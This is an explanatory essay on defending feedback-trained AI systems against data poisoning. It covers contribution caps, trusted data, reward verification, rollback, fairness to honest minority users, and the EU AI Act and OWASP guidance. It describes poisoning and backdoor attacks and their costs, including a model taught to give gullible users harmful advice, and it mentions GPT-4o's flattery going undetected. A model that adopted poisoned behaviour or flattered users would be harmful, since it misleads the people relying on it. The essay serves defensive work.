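Operators can act earliest by controlling who may contribute. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls attacks through feedback "model skewing" in its 2023 list of machine-learning risks. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) describes hackers supplying feedback that retrains a model to favour a particular outcome. OWASP's *ML08:2023 モデル歪曲 (Model Skewing)*, the Japanese edition of the entry, rates the attack as easy to carry out and hard to detect. It advises operators to give only authorised staff access to the feedback loop and to use digital signatures to check that feedback is authentic.

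That advice suits a company whose own staff label the data, but a chatbot with a thumbs-up button deliberately collects ratings from the public. A digital signature can show that a rating came from a particular account and that nobody altered it in transit, but it can't show that the rating was sincere.

Logins, phone numbers and minimum account ages rest on the assumptions that each extra account takes the attacker money or effort, and that a real person's account is more likely to be used honestly. If Microsoft's allegations are true, the Hotmail defendants got around both by opening millions of accounts and hiring people to click. Spammers who voted from hijacked webmail accounts didn't need to pass an identity check, because the owners had already done so.

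Continuous training gives attackers another opportunity. Companies usually keep training data on development systems that few people can reach. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that when a model keeps training on data collected while it runs, part of that data is in the runtime environment, where the company must also protect it.

### Setting a cap

A per-user cap limits what each dishonest account can do, on the assumption that some will get in. Suppose 200 poisoned examples are enough to teach a chatbot a falsehood, as they were in the small experiment with the invented animal. If each account can contribute five examples, the attacker needs 40 accounts. If each account can instead contribute 1% of a training set of a million examples, a single account can contribute 10,000, which is 50 times as many as the attacker needs.

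A 1% cap strictly limits what an attacker can do to some systems. For example, an attacker who supplied 1% of the new data could hardly move the average in Kloft and Laskov's detector. But the same cap is useless for a system that a fixed number of examples can poison, however much data it learns from. An operator who doesn't know which kind of system it has should cap the number of examples rather than their share of the data.

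Even then, 40 accounts aren't much of an obstacle. They would cost 60 cents at the price one Hotmail defendant allegedly charged, or $120 at the $3 that Selvam and colleagues estimated for a month's use of a phone number that X accepts. Cutting the cap to one example per account would raise the $120 to $600.

The cap also needs to cover a long enough period. If Cursor allowed five examples per account in each training cycle, one account could contribute 170 examples over the 34 cycles in a week, and two accounts could supply the 200 examples.

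A strict cap also discards a lot of honest data, because a few enthusiasts often supply most of it. Suppose 1,000 people give 100 ratings each and 20,000 people give two each. A cap of five keeps only 45,000 of the 140,000 ratings. The operator could reduce this loss by applying the cap separately to each subject. It could also refuse to train on a subject until, say, 50 accounts have rated answers about it. That would stop an attacker with 40 accounts, but also prevent the chatbot from learning anything that fewer than 50 people had asked about.

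Another method limits the attacker by splitting up the training data. The guide to adversarial machine learning from NIST (2025) describes defences that train a separate model on each part of the data and have the models vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for the right answer. Each poisoned example lands in only one part, so 199 of them can change at most 199 votes, and the right answer still wins by 501 to 499. If the operator puts everything from one account into the same part, the same guarantee holds against 199 malicious accounts, however much each one contributes.

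The guarantee depends on how large a majority the models start with. The models without poisoned data would have no data about the invented animal and might split almost evenly, so 40 poisoned models could determine the result. Each model also trains on only a thousandth of the data, and nobody is likely to train a thousand large language models for this purpose.

Earned reputation gives an account more weight as it proves reliable, which assumes that people who have been honest will stay honest. Under the Influence Limiter, a patient attacker can build up reputation and then use it to manipulate one product's rating. In the SafetyMix experiment, the filters that judged users' records had learned from the trolls.

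### What a little trusted data can do

An operator can also ignore a contribution's source and compare the contribution with trusted data. RONI, a spam-filter defence that tests each message before learning from it, failed when the attacker targeted an email unlike any in the test set. Trusted data is hard to get, so theorists have tried to work out how little is enough.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) allows most of the data to be fake. A share α of the examples is honest, and an attacker who has seen them chooses the rest. If α is half or less, no method can always find the right answer from this data alone, because the attacker can add a shifted copy of the honest data that looks equally plausible. But the operator can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Fake data does little harm if it resembles the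 honest data, and it forms its own cluster if it differs a lot.

Suppose a website collects estimates of how long a repair takes. The estimates cluster around two hours (30%), five hours (35%) and nine hours (35%). The operator believes that at least 30% are honest but doesn't know which. One trusted estimate of slightly over two hours is enough to identify the two-hour group as the honest one, even though it is the smallest.

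The list has roughly 1/α answers, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest, so it has about five if a fifth of the data is honest and about 100 if a hundredth is. The number of trusted examples needed to choose between them grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing from 100 takes only about three times as many as choosing from five. In one setting, a single trusted example is enough. Having less honest data affects accuracy more than it affects the number of trusted examples needed. When the operator estimates an average, the bound on the error is about 3.3 times as large with a tenth of the data honest as with half.

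The result assumes that the honest examples come independently from a single distribution without too much spread, and that the operator knows roughly how many are honest. It also assumes a convex loss, so training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Neural networks don't have a convex loss, and users with different tastes don't form a single distribution. Even for a simple linear classifier, which sorts items into two groups using a weighted sum, Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their general bound guarantees almost nothing, because a classifier that had learned nothing could meet it. The theory therefore provides much stronger guarantees for estimating averages than for training spam filters.

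In related work on crowd ratings, Steinhardt and colleagues show how the operator's own workload depends on its standards. If β is the share of items that are good, and ε is the share of bad items the operator will tolerate in its final selection, the number of items it has to check grows roughly as

1 ÷ (βε²).

Halving the tolerated share of bad items therefore quadruples the operator's work. It also multiplies the work of each rater by about 16.

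### Checking some of the rewards

Many systems learn by trial and error, which gives an attacker a different way to influence them. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, such as headlines for a web page, and learns from the reward each choice earns, such as a click. A good algorithm soon finds the best option and tries the others only about log T times over T rounds.

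*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can exploit this efficiency. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and changes the reward to zero whenever the algorithm picks anything except the attacker's favourite. The algorithm soon stops trying the other options, so the attacker has few rewards left to change. Over T rounds, the attack needs only about log T changes, so going from a million rounds to a billion increases the number by only half.

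The operator can recover with a similarly small number of checks. It verifies every reward during a trial period, picks the best option and then ignores all later rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to influence. With two options, the number of checks is proportional to

log T ÷ Δ²

where Δ is the difference between their average rewards. If one headline gets clicks from 10% of readers and the other from 5%, a million rounds require about 5,500 checks, times a constant. If the rates are 30% and 10%, the figure falls to about 350.

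An operator with a fixed budget of B checks can't always recover fully. If the attacker can change every unchecked reward, the worst-case loss per round is at least a constant times √(K/B), where K is the number of options, because B checks can't reliably separate options whose average rewards differ by less than about that much. With two options and 200 checks, this lower bound is the constant times a tenth of the maximum reward. Halving the bound takes four times as many checks.

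These results assume that each option's average reward never changes. A spam filter that committed to one set of rules and ignored later reports would soon be out of date. Rangi and colleagues also assume that a check reveals the true reward. A company can verify that a real customer clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer, but it still won't know whether the answer was good. An expert's judgement would be a better check, but much more expensive.

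### When false rewards can't work

Some systems are hard to poison even without any checks, because their rewards depend on each other. Suppose a recommender calculates the reward for a horror comedy as the average of the rewards for horror and comedy. No false reward can make the horror comedy rank above both, because an average can't be higher than both of its inputs. An attacker can promote horror more easily. If horror really earns 0.3 and comedy 0.9, the attacker can use false rewards to lower comedy to 0.1, which brings the horror comedy down to 0.2 and leaves horror on top.

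*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for linear Markov decision processes. These are problems with a sequence of decisions, in which the rewards and the chances of reaching each next situation are linear functions of known features. The test looks for false rewards that make the attacker's chosen action the best in every situation the attacker's plan leads to. They must leave the reward for the chosen action unchanged, so that the attacker no longer has to alter any rewards once the system complies.

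If such rewards exist, the attacker can control the system with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. Otherwise, the tampering needed grows at least in proportion to the length of training, even when the learning algorithm has no special defences.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the system adopted the attacker's goal in 97–100% of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88–93% of cases. The predictions were mostly right but not always, probably because the tasks aren't linear and the team had to approximate them.

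The water plant that Kravchik and Shabtai studied may have been hard to attack for a similar reason, since its sensor readings also constrain one another. But the theory assumes an attacker who can see and alter the system's rewards, while a chatbot user can only add ratings. Nobody has yet applied the test to a chatbot trained on public feedback.

### Testing the new version

Tests before release can catch damage from any source, but only if they cover whatever the attacker changed. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it. Comparing the system with a fixed baseline is a good check against slow poisoning, but the baseline must be clean.

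Hidden triggers are harder to test for. NIST cites research showing that defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. One method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Many others look for a fixed pattern in images. In a chatbot, the trigger could instead be a topic or a description of the user, as in the experiment where a model learned to give gullible users harmful advice.

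According to NIST, methods that search training data for poison work better when the data contains a lot of poison. This gives an attacker a reason to use as little as possible. It also means that catching a crude attack is weak evidence that a method would catch a careful one.

### Changing one user's copy

An operator can limit the damage by letting a person's feedback change only what that person sees. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends storing information from users in a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning, so the operator can change that information without retraining the model. If a user says their company's returns desk has moved, the chatbot can look up the new location when the same user asks again.

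This works well only if the operator keeps each user's information separate. If the public shares one database, a false entry can still reach everyone who asks a related question, just as a planted web page can.

Separation also helps only against attackers who want to reach other people through the shared model, whereas the planted memories and the attack in *The Like Trap* targeted each user directly. The operator loses most of what it wanted from feedback, because one user's correction no longer helps anyone else.

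### Undoing the damage

To recover from poisoning, an operator needs to know where its data came from. OWASP advises developers to track the origins of their data and keep versions of each dataset. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces a known attack back to the training examples responsible. Both require records that still exist when the operator discovers the problem. If a company has unlinked feedback from user accounts to protect privacy, it could find one poisoned example and still be unable to find others from the same person.

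Deleting the examples doesn't remove what the model has learned from them. The simplest remedy is to restore a version from before the attack, but as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, this can mean losing other improvements.

Alternatively, the operator can start from an old clean version and repeat the later training without the poisoned accounts. For a system like Composer, repeating a month of training might take less than a month, since the data already exists. But the logged reactions were to suggestions from the poisoned versions, and Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current model. The company would have to accept less accurate training or spend much of another month collecting new reactions to the clean version.

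### Honest users who look like attackers

Most of these defences also discount input from some honest people. Reputation systems give new users little weight because they have no record. A filter that measures disagreement may flag people whose language or opinions differ from the majority's. If fifty people from one town report the same answer as wrong on the same day, they might be running a campaign, or they might be correcting a real error about their town.

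Even an accurate filter can remove more honest users than attackers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of honest users. It flags 900 attackers and 1,980 honest users, so 69% of the accounts it flags are honest. If 1,500 of those honest users belong to a minority of 5,000, the minority loses 30% of its feedback, while other honest users lose about 0.5% of theirs.

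Attackers can make this worse by imitating a minority. Charikar and colleagues note that an attacker can place a fake cluster of data very close to a real one. The operator then has to either merge the two, which lets the fake data in, or risk splitting the real group.

One reply is that small groups also suffer when there is no defence. NIST describes attacks on a subpopulation, or group within the data, that need a number of poisoned examples proportional to the group's size. At the same ratio, attacking a group with 500 examples takes a hundredth as many poisoned examples as attacking one with 50,000. Because small groups take the fewest poisoned examples to attack, removing a filter that treats them unfairly could leave them worse off.

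A better answer is to measure and reduce the harm. The operator can set flagged feedback aside instead of deleting it, and have someone review a sample. In the example above, a random sample of 100 flagged accounts would contain about 69 honest ones, which should be reason enough to reconsider the filter. Counting false alarms separately for each language or region would show which groups the filter wrongly flags most often. The operator should also include examples from small groups in its trusted data, because Charikar and colleagues' method can recover a minority's answer only if the trusted examples come from that minority.

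Some real users will still be excluded. When the evidence for a new group of users looks the same as the evidence for a new group of fake accounts, any rule that excludes the fake accounts will exclude the users too. How many of these exclusions to accept depends on the stakes. A film site can trust newcomers more readily than a system that detects false readings in a water plant.

### When trusted raters are wrong or bought

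Trusted raters also make mistakes, and an attacker who knows who they are can try to bribe them. Suppose three raters label each item, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If an attacker bribes one of them to always answer wrongly, the majority is right only when both of the others are, so the error rate rises to 19%.

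A small trusted group is a tempting target for bribery because one bribe can have as much effect as many fake accounts. Operators can make bribery harder by assigning items at random, so that an attacker doesn't know whom to pay, and by mixing in test items whose correct answers the operators already know. The test items catch a rater who is wrong about everything, but probably not one who lies about a single product.

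Honest raters who share a background tend to make the same mistakes. Three raters who have never heard a dialect word may all mark it as an insult, and adding a fourth with the same background wouldn't help. Community Notes deals with this by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, but this rule leaves many helpful notes unpublished.

### What rules and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these protections by law. Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. The Act uses "feedback loops" more narrowly than usual, to mean biased outputs that influence a system's future inputs. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance, with measures, where appropriate,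 to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a source of natural shifts in data, separate from deliberate attacks. On this reading, the rule on feedback loops would cover honest users who reward flattery, and the rule on attacks would cover a campaign of false thumbs-up clicks. The two can look identical in a company's logs, so it would be sensible to prepare for both together. It's debatable whether a customer who clicks a button the company provides is an "unauthorised" party, although the explicit mention of data poisoning suggests that the Act is meant to cover such attacks.

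Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety laws. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. A system that keeps learning could lose this exemption if ordinary retraining counts as such a change. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

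Most of the systems in the table probably aren't high-risk under the Act, which mainly concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing. A detector like the one in the water plant might be, if its maker intended it to protect people's health or safety.

NIST's guide is voluntary and mainly gives defenders a common vocabulary. It classifies poisoning by what the attacker wants. Availability attacks degrade the whole system, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes did. Targeted attacks change the answers on a few items, like the lesson about the invented animal. Backdoor attacks depend on a trigger. Model poisoning changes the model directly, for example through malicious updates in federated learning.

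NIST also distinguishes attackers by whether they control the labels. In what it calls a clean-label attack, they control only the examples, as with the spam sent to SpamBayes. Chatbot users who rate responses control the labels but have little control over the examples, so defences designed for one kind of attacker may not work against the other.

OWASP's model-skewing entry gives more practical advice. It recommends that operators clean feedback before training on it, watch for anomalies and compare the model's predictions with real outcomes. This last check is useful for fraud detection, where operators eventually learn which payments were fraudulent, but much less so for a chatbot that gives personal advice. The entry also recommends regular retraining on verified data. Retraining more often on unverified data would give attackers more chances to skew the model.

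OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of security risks for language models in August, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Data and model poisoning is still on the list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and prompt injection remains the top risk. Neither Article 15 nor OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning mentions a limit on how much one account may contribute, so operators have to set their own.
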